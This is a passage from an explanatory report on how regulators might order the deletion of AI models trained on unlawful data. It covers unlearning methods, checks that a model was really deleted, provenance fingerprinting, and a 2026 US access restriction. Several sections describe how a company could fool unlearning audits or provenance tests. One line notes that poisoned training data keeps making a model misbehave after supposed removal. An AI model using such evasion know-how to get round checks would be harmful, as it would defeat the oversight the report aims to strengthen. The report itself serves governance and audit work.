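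Voluntary promises to keep models are less of an obstacle. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models that it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the commitment with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. Even without the exception, a company's promise could not override a lawful order. But an investigator should add such an archive to the inventory.

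The order should also require the company to keep its training logs, the inventory, and the fingerprints of the deleted files. Without the logs, nobody can later work out which successors came from the deleted model. The fingerprints let investigators recognise an identical copy, but they won't match an altered one. To identify an altered copy, investigators might need the original weights for comparison, which is an argument for keeping a sealed copy of them for a limited time if there is good reason to suspect a leak.

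### Copies beyond the order's reach

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't delete their copies. In April 2024, Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM-2 and quickly took it down because nobody had tested it for toxic output, but others had already downloaded and reshared it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Microsoft had used a standard open-source licence and could not withdraw the permission it had given, so the people who kept the model were breaking no rule.

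Stolen weights are legally different because the thief has no right to them, but the practical problem is similar. The regulator doesn't know who has the files, and the thief will not respond to an order. Deleting the developer's own copies may still be justified if the developer obtained its data unlawfully. If the aim is to eliminate a dangerous model, deletion comes too late. It could leave criminals with the only working copies, and researchers would have to study the threat without the model.

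Distillation abroad is even harder to undo. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials defended it in July as standard practice, according to Reuters.

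Suppose the accusations are true, and an American regulator later orders the deletion of one of the American models that were distilled because its developer used unlawful data. Under the "in whole or in part" wording, the Chinese companies' models would count as affected work product. But the order would bind only the American developer and those acting with it. The Chinese companies trained their own weights on their own machines, and some of them have made those weights public. Deletion would at least prevent further distillation of the American model, but switching off public access would also stop outsiders from distilling it, without destroying it.

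### What a regulator can still do

The quickest step is to get the model removed from the sites where people find it. A platform such as Hugging Face can take down a page in minutes and use fingerprints to block identical uploads. But altered copies would get through, and people can share files directly, so removal stops casual users more than determined ones. The regulator also needs the platform's cooperation or legal power over it, because an FTC order against the developer does not automatically bind a platform that has done nothing wrong.

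Licences could give developers some control over models they have released, if they plan for it before the release. Gagnon and colleagues propose open-source licences that let a developer require users to update to a new version, accept new restrictions or stop using the model. The developer would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, treat similar users alike and allow them time to switch. In one example, a developer learns that others are using its workplace-safety model for mass surveillance. The developer could ban that use and give everyone 30 days to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice.

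With such a licence, a regulator could order the developer to revoke everyone's permission. Companies that check their software licences would probably comply. The authors themselves doubt that changing the licence files alone would reach every later user, and a thief would ignore the change. The new licences also don't apply retroactively, so models already released under ordinary open-source licences would stay available. Developers may hesitate to adopt the new licences, since businesses will be reluctant to build products on a model that its developer can withdraw.

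Bans on use are more promising because they do not depend on finding every file. Avast, for instance, may not sell or license models derived from its users' browsing data for advertising. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, WW and Kurbo must not use or benefit from the children's information they collected before the order. A ban on "benefitting" could cover successor models without defining affected work product, though a company could fairly complain that the term is vague.

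A ban works best against businesses that have something to lose by breaking it. A bank or a hospital will not knowingly run a prohibited model, and a cloud company that could face penalties will not knowingly host one. A ban may be enough if the purpose is to take away the gains from unlawful data, because a model that no reputable company can buy or host earns very little.

A ban does much less against a person who wants to misuse a model in private, especially if the model is small. Someone can run a small image generator on an ordinary computer at home, and no regulator would notice. A model like Kimi K3 usually needs a data centre, whose owner the regulator can identify. The regulator's advantage with large models will shrink as people compress them and distil them into smaller ones.

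## Removing the effect of the data and keeping the model

A company facing a deletion order may offer to remove the effect of the unlawful data from its model instead of deleting the model. If this works, its customers keep their service. Companies and researchers call this "unlearning", but they use the word for several very different methods, some of which leave every weight unchanged.

### What exact removal means

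Call the full training set D, the data the company must remove F, and the rest R. Ideally, the company would end up with the model it would have had if it had trained only on R. But there is no single such model, because training is partly random. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Researchers therefore look at all the models that training could produce and the probability of each. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require these probabilities to be the same after removal as after retraining without the data:

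distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

If this holds, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the company removed F or never used it.

A weaker definition, borrowed from a field called differential privacy, allows a small difference, which two numbers, ε and δ, limit. Take anything the model might do, such as reciting a patient's phone number:

probability after unlearning ≤ e^ε × probability after retraining + δ

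The same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose a retrained model would have a 2% chance of reciting the number. If δ is negligible, the unlearned model's chance is at most about 2.2% when ε is 0.1, but could be as high as about 40% when ε is 3. A company's "mathematical guarantee" therefore means very little unless the company states ε and δ.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. Many methods published as unlearning instead train a model to refuse certain questions, or make certain answers less likely. These methods can be useful, but a regulator should find out which kind a company is offering.

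### Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch on R automatically meets the exact definition, but it removes only the data that the company finds. If some of the unlawful texts are also in a web crawl that nobody checked, the new model will also be trained on them.

If the company added the unlawful data late, for example during fine-tuning, it can return to the last checkpoint saved before then instead of retraining from the beginning. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested a very precise version of this on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The software logged the order of the training examples, the random numbers and the other settings at every step. To remove examples, it reloaded a checkpoint from before their first use and repeated the rest of the run with those examples blanked out. When it removed a random 5% of the examples from the largest model's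 training, all 2,775,208,960 parameters were identical to those from a separate run that had also left those examples out.

The log for that run took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint, so regulators could reasonably ask developers to keep such logs. A company can't use the method without a log and a suitable checkpoint. The experiments also ran on one chip at a time. Frontier developers use many thousands, and calculations spread across that many chips are much harder to repeat exactly.

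The method saves little when the data is scattered, because the company has to restart training from a point before the first unlawful example. If m unlawful examples fall at random positions in a single pass through the data, the company can expect to repeat about m ÷ (m + 1) of the run, which is 50% for one example and 95% for 20. Removing the random 5% took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. An investigator should therefore ask when in training the company used the data.

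### Training in separable parts

A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove data by planning for removal in advance. In Bourtoule and colleagues' method, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between models during training. The system combines the models' outputs by vote. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that is 5% of the system. The developer can also train on each shard slice by slice and save a checkpoint before each slice, which makes a single removal up to 1.5 times faster on average.

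The saving shrinks quickly as the number of records grows. If the records are scattered at random, each has a 19 in 20 chance of missing a given shard. The chance that all k records miss it is (1 − 1/20)^k, so the expected share of the system to retrain is:

1 − (1 − 1/20)^k

| Scattered records to remove | Expected share to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

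Bourtoule and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that the advantage disappeared once there were about three times as many records as shards.

This may be good enough for a company that occasionally gets a request to erase one person's data. But a regulator's case usually involves a whole dataset, such as the hypothetical archive of 125,000 books. If the developer had scattered the books over 20 shards, or even 1,000, every shard would contain some of them, and the developer would have to retrain the whole system.

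The developer could avoid this by putting all of a supplier's data in one shard, then dropping that shard if the supplier turned out to be dishonest. Achille and colleagues warn that a model trained on a single type of data may be too narrow to be very useful, and that combining many such models could make the whole system much worse.

Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy. On two simple tasks, SISA with 20 shards removed a handful of records 4.6 and 2.5 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, it was only 1.4 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, but removing any of that public data would require retraining the starting model.

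Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public web text. Then they made seven copies of some of its layers and trained each copy on a different dataset, such as news, computer code or Reddit posts, while keeping the public part fixed. A small component called a router chooses which parts process each token. The combined model has 37 billion parameters, and its operator can drop a dataset by removing the part trained on it, with no further training. When the researchers removed the news part, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed.

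They also measured the cost of keeping the parts separate, in a smaller version with four datasets:

| Model | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Separate parts | 47.8 |
| All data together, similar computing power, half the data | 46.3 |
| All data together, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

A loss of about four points compared with the best joint model is noticeable, but a developer that expects legal trouble might accept it. The guarantee covers only data that is in a removable part and nowhere else. In the version that scored 47.8, the private datasets also helped select public examples for tuning the router, so a trace of a dropped dataset could remain. A regulator could object to that under an order that covers anything "developed using" the data.

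A company can't add separable parts to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example. Legislators could encourage separable training for future models, but that won't help a regulator investigating an existing one.

### Removal with a mathematical guarantee

For simple models, a company can estimate how the weights would have turned out without certain records. As Bourtoule and colleagues describe it, a method by Guo and colleagues corrects the weights once and adds random noise to hide the remaining error. This gives a guarantee of the ε kind without retraining. It works for models similar to linear regression, which add up weighted inputs. For a neural network, Guo and colleagues had to train most of the network on public data or with added noise, keep that part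 fixed, and correct only the rest.

Developers can also use differential privacy, which adds noise throughout training so that no single record can influence the model much. Achille and colleagues observe that, in principle, this leaves nothing to remove when one person asks for erasure. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the influence is small but never zero, because a model that no record influenced would have learned nothing.

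The size of the dataset is a bigger problem for a regulator. In the standard calculation, ε grows in proportion to the number of records. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 10 for 100 records. Including those records could then change the probability of a result by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee is worthless. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the model worse. When Achille and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had tested the method on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

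### Approximate unlearning in language models

For large language models, researchers mostly use methods that don't guarantee the data's effect is gone. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the unwanted text less well. Engineers often combine this with ordinary training on some of the data they want to keep, to limit the damage to the rest of the model's abilities. Other methods train the model to prefer a different answer, or disrupt its internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. All of them take far less computation than retraining, but the company has to test the model to show that they worked.

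The best-known tests of machine unlearning date from 2024. In TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, try to remove the effect of some of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those examples. MUSE uses news articles and books, and also tests whether the model still reproduces them verbatim. WMDP consists of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Yoon, Jun and No point out that WMDP measures whether a model has become worse at a subject, not whether the effect of a particular dataset has been removed.

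The latest comparison, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), suggests that the methods still have serious weaknesses. It tested eleven of them on TOFU, checking whether each one removed the examples, preserved the model's other knowledge, kept outsiders from detecting what it had removed, and left the company with evidence of the removal. No method passed all four tests. Seven clearly removed the examples, but ten of the eleven did too much damage to what the model was supposed to keep. The only one that avoided this damage let outsiders easily detect which data it had removed. This matters for privacy because it reveals that the model once contained someone's data.

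Tiwary and colleagues propose an addition that raised the average scores for removal and for retained knowledge from about 0.75 to 0.90. But their system still uses the original model to draft each answer, then rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. A company could report excellent results with this system while still running the model it was supposed to give up. Under a deletion order, the regulator should treat the system as an output filter.

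Removed knowledge can also come back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied several methods to language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then briefly trained the models further. In one set of experiments, they removed scientific abstracts and computer code from a model with 6 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on the removed and kept data at each stage:

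| Experiment | Removed data: before, after unlearning, after further training | Kept data: before, after unlearning, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, small changes to the weights | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% |
| 100 requests, changes ten times larger | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |
| 50 requests, changes mainly to the most relevant weights | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |

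Small changes to the model seemed to remove almost all of the data's effect, but all of it came back. The removal lasted when the changes were large, because they ruined the model. The last experiment came closest to what a regulator would want, although the model still lost 12 points on the data it was supposed to keep.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. In the first two experiments, the further training used the removed data itself, and even a model that had never seen that data would have learned something from it. The last experiment used only unrelated data, which is a much easier test to pass. But Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. In the cases where the knowledge came back, that activity had changed relatively little, which supports their view that the methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge.

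This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. But developers also fine-tune and compress closed models, and Yoon, Jun and No cite research in which such routine steps restored removed information. A company could therefore undo its own unlearning by accident.

A low score on the removed data is also weak evidence that the company has given up what it gained. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer that trains its model on another company's worked maths solutions without permission. After "unlearning", the model can no longer answer those questions, but it is still better at maths than if it had never been trained on the solutions. To detect this, the regulator needs to test the model on new maths problems and compare it with a model that never had the solutions. Yoon, Jun and No also report that existing methods often fail on poisoned data, which are examples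 planted to make a model misbehave. The misbehaviour continues after the examples have supposedly been removed.

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. The largest model in Xu and colleagues' experiments was 1/200th the size of Kimi K3, so these results are only a rough guide to how the methods would work on a frontier model.

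### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and preventing certain outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. A filter can stop a chatbot from displaying someone's address while the address remains in the weights. A model retrained without a person's data may still produce that information by combining what it learned from other data with what a user types in. For example, it might correctly guess someone's illness from their age, job and neighbourhood, having learned from the data of similar people who agreed to its use.

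CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's holiday photos from Disney parks. Shi and colleagues measured a similar effect in text. They gave a model the openings of 10,000 maths documents it had never seen, and for 0.1% of them it produced a continuation nearly identical to the original. When they added the part trained on those documents, the figure was 0.7%. So if a model recites a text that a company says it has removed, that alone does not prove the company cheated.

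A filter that blocks a person's address usually requires the company to keep some record of the address, which conflicts with an order to erase it. Users of an open-weight model can also leave the filter off. If the goal is to prevent dangerous uses, nobody can say exactly which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all that chemistry from a model would make it much less useful.

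The law may not require perfect removal. Bogen and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or Microsoft, largely accept this themselves. They expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and they note that some privacy laws excuse deletion that would take disproportionate effort. They also cite a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

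Yoon, Jun and No agree that not answering is often enough if the only aim is to keep information from users. Filtering is therefore a fairly strong reply when a person wants a chatbot to stop revealing their address. It is much weaker when a company took the data unlawfully and the regulator wants to take back what it gained, because a filter lets the company keep all of it. The Google judgment doesn't help such a company much either, since it concerned links to other people's web pages, not a product Google had built from unlawful data.

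### Which method fits which order

| What the order requires | Methods that could satisfy it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model and everything made from it | Retraining from scratch, or from a checkpoint saved before the company used the data | The cost, if the company used the data early in training |
| Remove one supplier's dataset | Dropping the part trained on it, if there is one; otherwise retraining | The same data may also be in other parts |
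| Erase one person's records | Retraining one part, or a mathematical guarantee for a simple model | Neither is available for most existing language models |
| Stop the model from revealing personal data or reciting texts | Filters, approximate unlearning, or both | Users of an open-weight model can undo them |
| Give up a skill gained from unlawful data | Retraining | The developer may dispute where the skill came from |
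| Remove a dangerous ability, whatever data it came from | Approximate unlearning and filters on a closed model | The ability may return after further training |

For the hypothetical language model, a regulator could accept a filter that blocks passages from the archive as a stopgap until the developer has trained a successor without them. The order would also have to prohibit the developer from training that successor on the current model's outputs.

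## Checking that a model has been deleted

When the deadline in a deletion order passes, the company reports that the model is gone. An inspector can confirm this for one server at a time, but nobody can look everywhere. Suppose a company has 10,000 storage drives and one of them still holds a copy of the weights. An inspector who examines 500 drives at random has a small chance of finding it:

500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%.

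Regulators have almost no chance of finding a copy of a model kept on a portable drive in somebody's desk. They therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and on making it risky for a company to falsely report that it has deleted a model.

### Certificates of deletion

Regulators mostly rely on a certificate of deletion, which in FTC cases is usually a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It costs the regulator almost nothing and makes one person responsible for its accuracy. Perjury can lead to five years in US federal prison, so a careful executive will order a proper search before signing.

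But a certificate contains only what the signatory knows and chooses to disclose. The certificates in the Cambridge Analytica case did not prove that the data had been deleted, and Clarifai's reportedly did not cover its models.

FTC orders usually also require the company to keep records and file compliance reports, so anyone who lies about a deletion has to keep the story consistent for years. Some orders require an outside assessor, who typically reviews the company's privacy or security programme every two years. The assessor can check that the company has a deletion procedure, but doesn't normally search for surviving copies of a particular model.

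None of the FTC's deletion cases seems to have produced published results from an independent search of the company's systems or independent tests of its later models. The agency may have done more checks in private.

The financial penalty for hiding a model may also be too low. A company that violates a final FTC order owes a little over $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a court treated one hidden model as one continuing violation, a year would cost:

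$50,000 × 365 = about $18 million.

At that rate, the penalty would take eleven years to equal the $200 million cost of retraining the hypothetical language model. But a court could count the violations differently, and Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier FTC order. Still, the threat of prison probably worries an executive more than the daily penalty.

### Inventories and logs

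An inventory of copies is most useful if the regulator gets it before the company expects a deletion order. Investigators can then compare it with the deletion report and ask about any copy missing from the report, though this will not uncover copies that were never in the inventory.

Storage bills provide a rough cross-check. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, deleting the 2,042 terabytes in the hypothetical inventory should cut the combined bills of the developer and the companies that store copies for it by about $41,000 a month. If the bills hardly change, somebody has kept a lot of files. But a compressed copy of half a terabyte costs only $10 a month to store, which no auditor would notice.

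Access logs record who opened or copied the weights, and transfer logs record what left the company's network. They can reveal a copy that an engineer sent to a university two years ago and forgot about. They won't show copies made before the company started logging, or after an administrator switched the logging off.

A company could also edit its logs afterwards. A hash chain, one of the methods for checking unlearning described in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), can reveal such edits. Each log entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If the company sends the regulator the latest code every week, it can't change earlier entries without the regulator noticing. But it can still leave a transfer out of the log when it happens.

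### Erasing storage and destroying keys

Ordinary deletion often removes only a file's entry in the drive's index. The contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them, and recovery software may be able to read them. The standard US guidance on erasing data is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the second revision of Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When it announced the draft, NIST described sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A regulator should therefore specify whether the erasure has to defeat recovery software or a well-equipped laboratory.

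A company can overwrite or shred its own drives, but it can't shred a cloud provider's drive that also holds other customers' files. The practical method there is cryptographic erase, in which the company stores the weights only in encrypted form and destroys the key when it has to delete them. Without the key, 1,400 terabytes of checkpoints become unreadable at once, including any backups encrypted with the same key.

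The revised guidelines cover cryptographic erase in more detail than before, including how to destroy the keys and when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages (NIST, 2025). The guidance on keys managed by others matters for frontier developers because a cloud company may manage their keys or hold a spare. For most other techniques, the guidelines refer readers to outside standards such as IEEE 2883.

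An assessor can watch engineers destroy an encryption key, check the key-management records, and then try to open a sample of the files. This is good evidence that nobody can use those encrypted files any more, but it doesn't rule out other copies that are unencrypted or encrypted with a different key. Engineers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so somebody with access to the machines could have saved an unencrypted copy then.

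### Computing use and whistleblowers

A hidden model earns money only if somebody runs it. Inspectors can compare a company's records of chip use with the models it admits to having, and ask about any use those models don't explain. That could expose a company that secretly serves millions of customers with a model it claims to have deleted.

Smaller uses are easy to hide. A company with 100,000 chips could run a hidden model on 64 of them, the number Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, and use only 0.064% of its chips. A few engineers could use the model to write training data for its successor, and the work would look much like any other research. Reuel and colleagues list verifying computing workloads among the open problems in technical AI governance, so a regulator can't simply buy a reliable tool for this.

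If a company deliberately hides a copy of a model, its employees are the best source of evidence. Someone has to store the copy, load it and explain the results to colleagues, and anyone involved could report it. EU law already protects employees who report breaches of data protection rules. A deletion order could go further by requiring the company to give its engineers the regulator's contact details and to release them from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a surviving copy.

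Rewarding whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. That formula would yield nothing in a deletion case without a fine, so a regulator would need to offer a fixed reward. Even a generous reward won't work if the only person who knows about a copy wants to keep it.

### Recognising the model under another name

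A company could slightly fine-tune a model it was ordered to delete and sell it as a new one. The new files would not match the cryptographic fingerprint of the originals, so investigators need a test that detects whether one model was derived from another. Researchers call this a provenance test. Some of these tests compare the models' answers, and others compare their weights.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same random text openings and counting how often they produced the same next token. Because unrelated models sometimes agree too, the researchers also measured how often the suspected derivative agreed with a set of control models. They concluded that it was derived from the supposed parent only if it agreed with that parent significantly more often than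 with any of the controls.

The experiment covered more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 openings, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Using more openings found more derived models but also produced more false matches, because independently developed models can resemble each other. For example, two medical models may give similar answers because they were built for the same purpose.

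*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model derives from the original by checking whether it makes the same unusual mistakes. The method starts with 3,000 public multiple-choice questions and keeps those on which the original model picks the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model seldom picks that answer. The best 40 questions, with the original's wrong answers, form a provenance fingerprint. The suspect model then answers each question with the options in four different orders, which gives 160 answers to compare.

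The evaluation covered 770 comparisons among 56 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, the new test identified 87.8% of related pairs, against 19.4% for the method of Nikolić and colleagues. Much of that gap arose because some original models received questions as plain text while most suspect models received them as chat messages. When every model received plain text, the new test identified 89.8% of related pairs and the best older method 81.6%.

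A 1% error rate is still a problem if a regulator screens many models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a download site derive from the deleted one. At the published rates, the test would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged models would be false positives. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their scores as the only basis for enforcement. A match would still give the regulator good reason to demand the developer's training records.

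Comparing weights requires the suspect model's files but may be more accurate. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples fixed positions in the files, reading about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, and compares several statistical patterns. In testing, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

The trial was very small. Although it recorded no errors, by a common rule of thumb the true rate of false accusations could still be nearly 3%, and the test could miss about a fifth of derived models. The comparisons also reused the same few models, so they were not fully independent.

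The two 2026 tests differ in how they handle derived models:

| How somebody made the new model | Comparing answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Comparing weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Included in the 87.8% | Found in every case tried |
| Compression | Included in the 87.8% | One format matched its parent almost perfectly; with another, the test gave no verdict |
| Merging | Included in the 87.8% | Can often estimate each parent's share, if investigators name the candidates |
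| Adding layers | Not tested separately | Reported no match for a model stretched from 32 layers to 48 |
| Distillation into an unrelated model | Not tested | Cannot detect it |

The entry on distillation is easy to misread because the study by Zhang and colleagues includes "distilled" models. One is a Mistral model that its developer trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The study counts it as a relative of Mistral, whose weights it started from, so a correct result isn't evidence that the test could identify DeepSeek as the teacher. Comparing weights can't identify the teacher, because the student never received the teacher's weights. Investigators will need the training logs if a company distils a model before deleting it.

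A model may also be derived from several others. When a tested model had two true sources among 50 candidates, the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) found both in 96% of trials. It returned 2.1 models on average, so it seldom included an unrelated one.

All these error rates are for cases where nobody is trying to defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from a public collection, so a company could train its model to answer them differently. A regulator should write its own questions and keep them secret. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that rearranging a model's weights without changing its behaviour defeats most of their comparisons, though one is designed to survive it. No provenance test can find a copy on a disconnected drive.

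### Keeping a reference

Someone has to prepare a reference before the model is deleted, because afterwards there is no original to compare a suspect model with. The reference can be a fingerprint rather than the whole model. The answer-based fingerprint is a list of 40 questions and answers, and the weight-based one takes up about 1.5 megabytes. Nobody could run the model from either, so a regulator can store them at little risk. The regulator should make the fingerprints itself from the files that serve customers, because a dishonest company could supply the fingerprint of a different model.

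A fingerprint works only with the test it was made for, so a regulator that kept only a 2026 fingerprint couldn't use a much better test developed in 2028. Keeping a sealed, encrypted copy of the weights would solve that, but it would also preserve the model that the order was supposed to destroy. Fingerprints should be enough for most data-based deletions, unless the regulator has good grounds to suspect a leak.

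### Checking a claim of unlearning

If the regulator let the company keep the model and remove the effect of the data, the inspector must check how much of that effect remains. Xue and colleagues divide the available checks into two groups. Checks that test the model's answers need few resources and often no access to the weights, but they give no guarantee. Those that examine the weights or repeat parts of the training can give mathematical guarantees, but they need internal records and a lot of storage and computing, and often work only with particular unlearning methods.

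Both kinds of check assume a fairly honest company. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a provider could pass either kind while keeping the information it claimed to have removed. Xue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey. Such deception is possible partly because different training data can produce almost the same weights, so a plausible training record does not prove which data the company used.

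The audit that Tiwary and colleagues propose has a related weakness, which is that a company can train its model to score well. The company measures how much less likely the new model is than the original to produce each text. A large drop for the removed data combined with a small drop for everything else counts as evidence of removal. When a method scores badly, the researchers train the model further to widen this difference, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the data's effect has been removed. The company also runs the audit itself and has to keep the original model to do so. An outside auditor should hold the original and use measures that the company did not train for.

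Auditors can also test a company's mathematical guarantee that its model differs from a retrained one by no more than a set limit, ε. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a method for finding evidence that ε is higher than the company claims. The method can disprove the claim but not prove it. The auditor also needs to know the training and unlearning methods, the order of the data and the starting weights, which a regulator would probably have to demand from the company.

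### Auditing as a game

How often should a regulator test, if every test costs money and may miss the violation? Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game. The company chooses ε, and a lower value means more thorough removal but a worse model. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, and fines the company if it fails any of them. In the simplest version:

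chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × ε)

Suppose a fine is worth as much as 20 tests cost, and the auditor wants the highest fine income after costs. Their formula then gives these best choices, where the number of tests is an average:

| Company's ε | Best number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

When more people ask for deletion, thorough removal does more damage to the model, so the company becomes less thorough. Careless removal is easier to detect, so the auditor needs fewer tests to catch it. Lin and colleagues' main result is that the auditor does best by inspecting less when fines are high and requests are numerous. They also find that announcing the number of tests in advance always improves the auditor's overall result, which combines money and compliance. But an auditor who cares mainly about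 money will announce fewer tests, and the company will then remove less.

A regulator should be careful with this advice because the analysis counts fines as income, which an authority trying to get data out of a model has no reason to do. The analysis also assumes that the auditor has the best possible tests, knows how much removal damages the company's model, and can treat each test as independent. At an ε of 0.1, thirty independent tests would catch the company 95% of the time. If all thirty miss the same violations, the chance could be as low as that of a single test, about 10%. Because a dishonest provider can easily deceive existing checks, a few different kinds of test are probably more useful than many repetitions of one.

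The experiments used a digit-recognition model with 7,850 parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large models. The game also doesn't cover the deletion of a whole model. If a company keeps a copy offline, there may be nothing to test.

### What a regulator could reasonably demand

How much evidence a regulator should require depends on what a hidden copy would be worth. A company has little reason to risk perjury over the face recognition model that costs $200,000 to retrain, and months of inspection could cost more than the model. For a frontier model, the regulator should assume that somebody will at least be tempted to keep a copy.

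| Evidence | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A sworn list of every model checked, deleted or kept | The same, signed by a named executive, with statements from the engineers who did the work |
| Inventory | The company's list, checked against training records | A list that investigators compile before the order, including copies at cloud companies and customers |
| Erasure | Deletion records from the company and its storage provider | An outside assessor who watches the destruction of keys and tests a sample of the storage |
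| Logs | Whatever access records exist | Access and transfer logs in a hash chain, with the latest code sent to the regulator weekly |
| Computing use | None | Records of large jobs for two years, with unannounced spot checks |
| Reference | Both kinds of provenance fingerprint | The same, and a sealed copy for a limited time if there are signs of a leak |
| Later checks | A provenance test of the next product | A provenance test and training records for every new model for two years |
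| Staff | A contact address for reports | Interviews under oath, protection from retaliation and a fixed reward |

These measures demand a lot of a frontier developer, but a well-run company would keep most of the records anyway. The provenance tests are the least certain measure, because Kimi K3 is 200 times the size of the largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Together, the measures would make it difficult for a company to sell a deleted frontier model or build openly on it, but they would not rule out a copy on a drive in a safe. If even one such copy would be intolerable, the regulator also has to control who can run the model.

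## Restricting a frontier model that is already in use

A government can control who runs a frontier model without having its weights deleted or disclosed. The United States did this in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The European Commission has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model since 2 August 2026. It has discussed recall publicly, but by early December there was no sign that it had used the power.

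### The US order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same technology as the more powerful Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, according to the email security company Paubox. Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, Bloomberg Government reports in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

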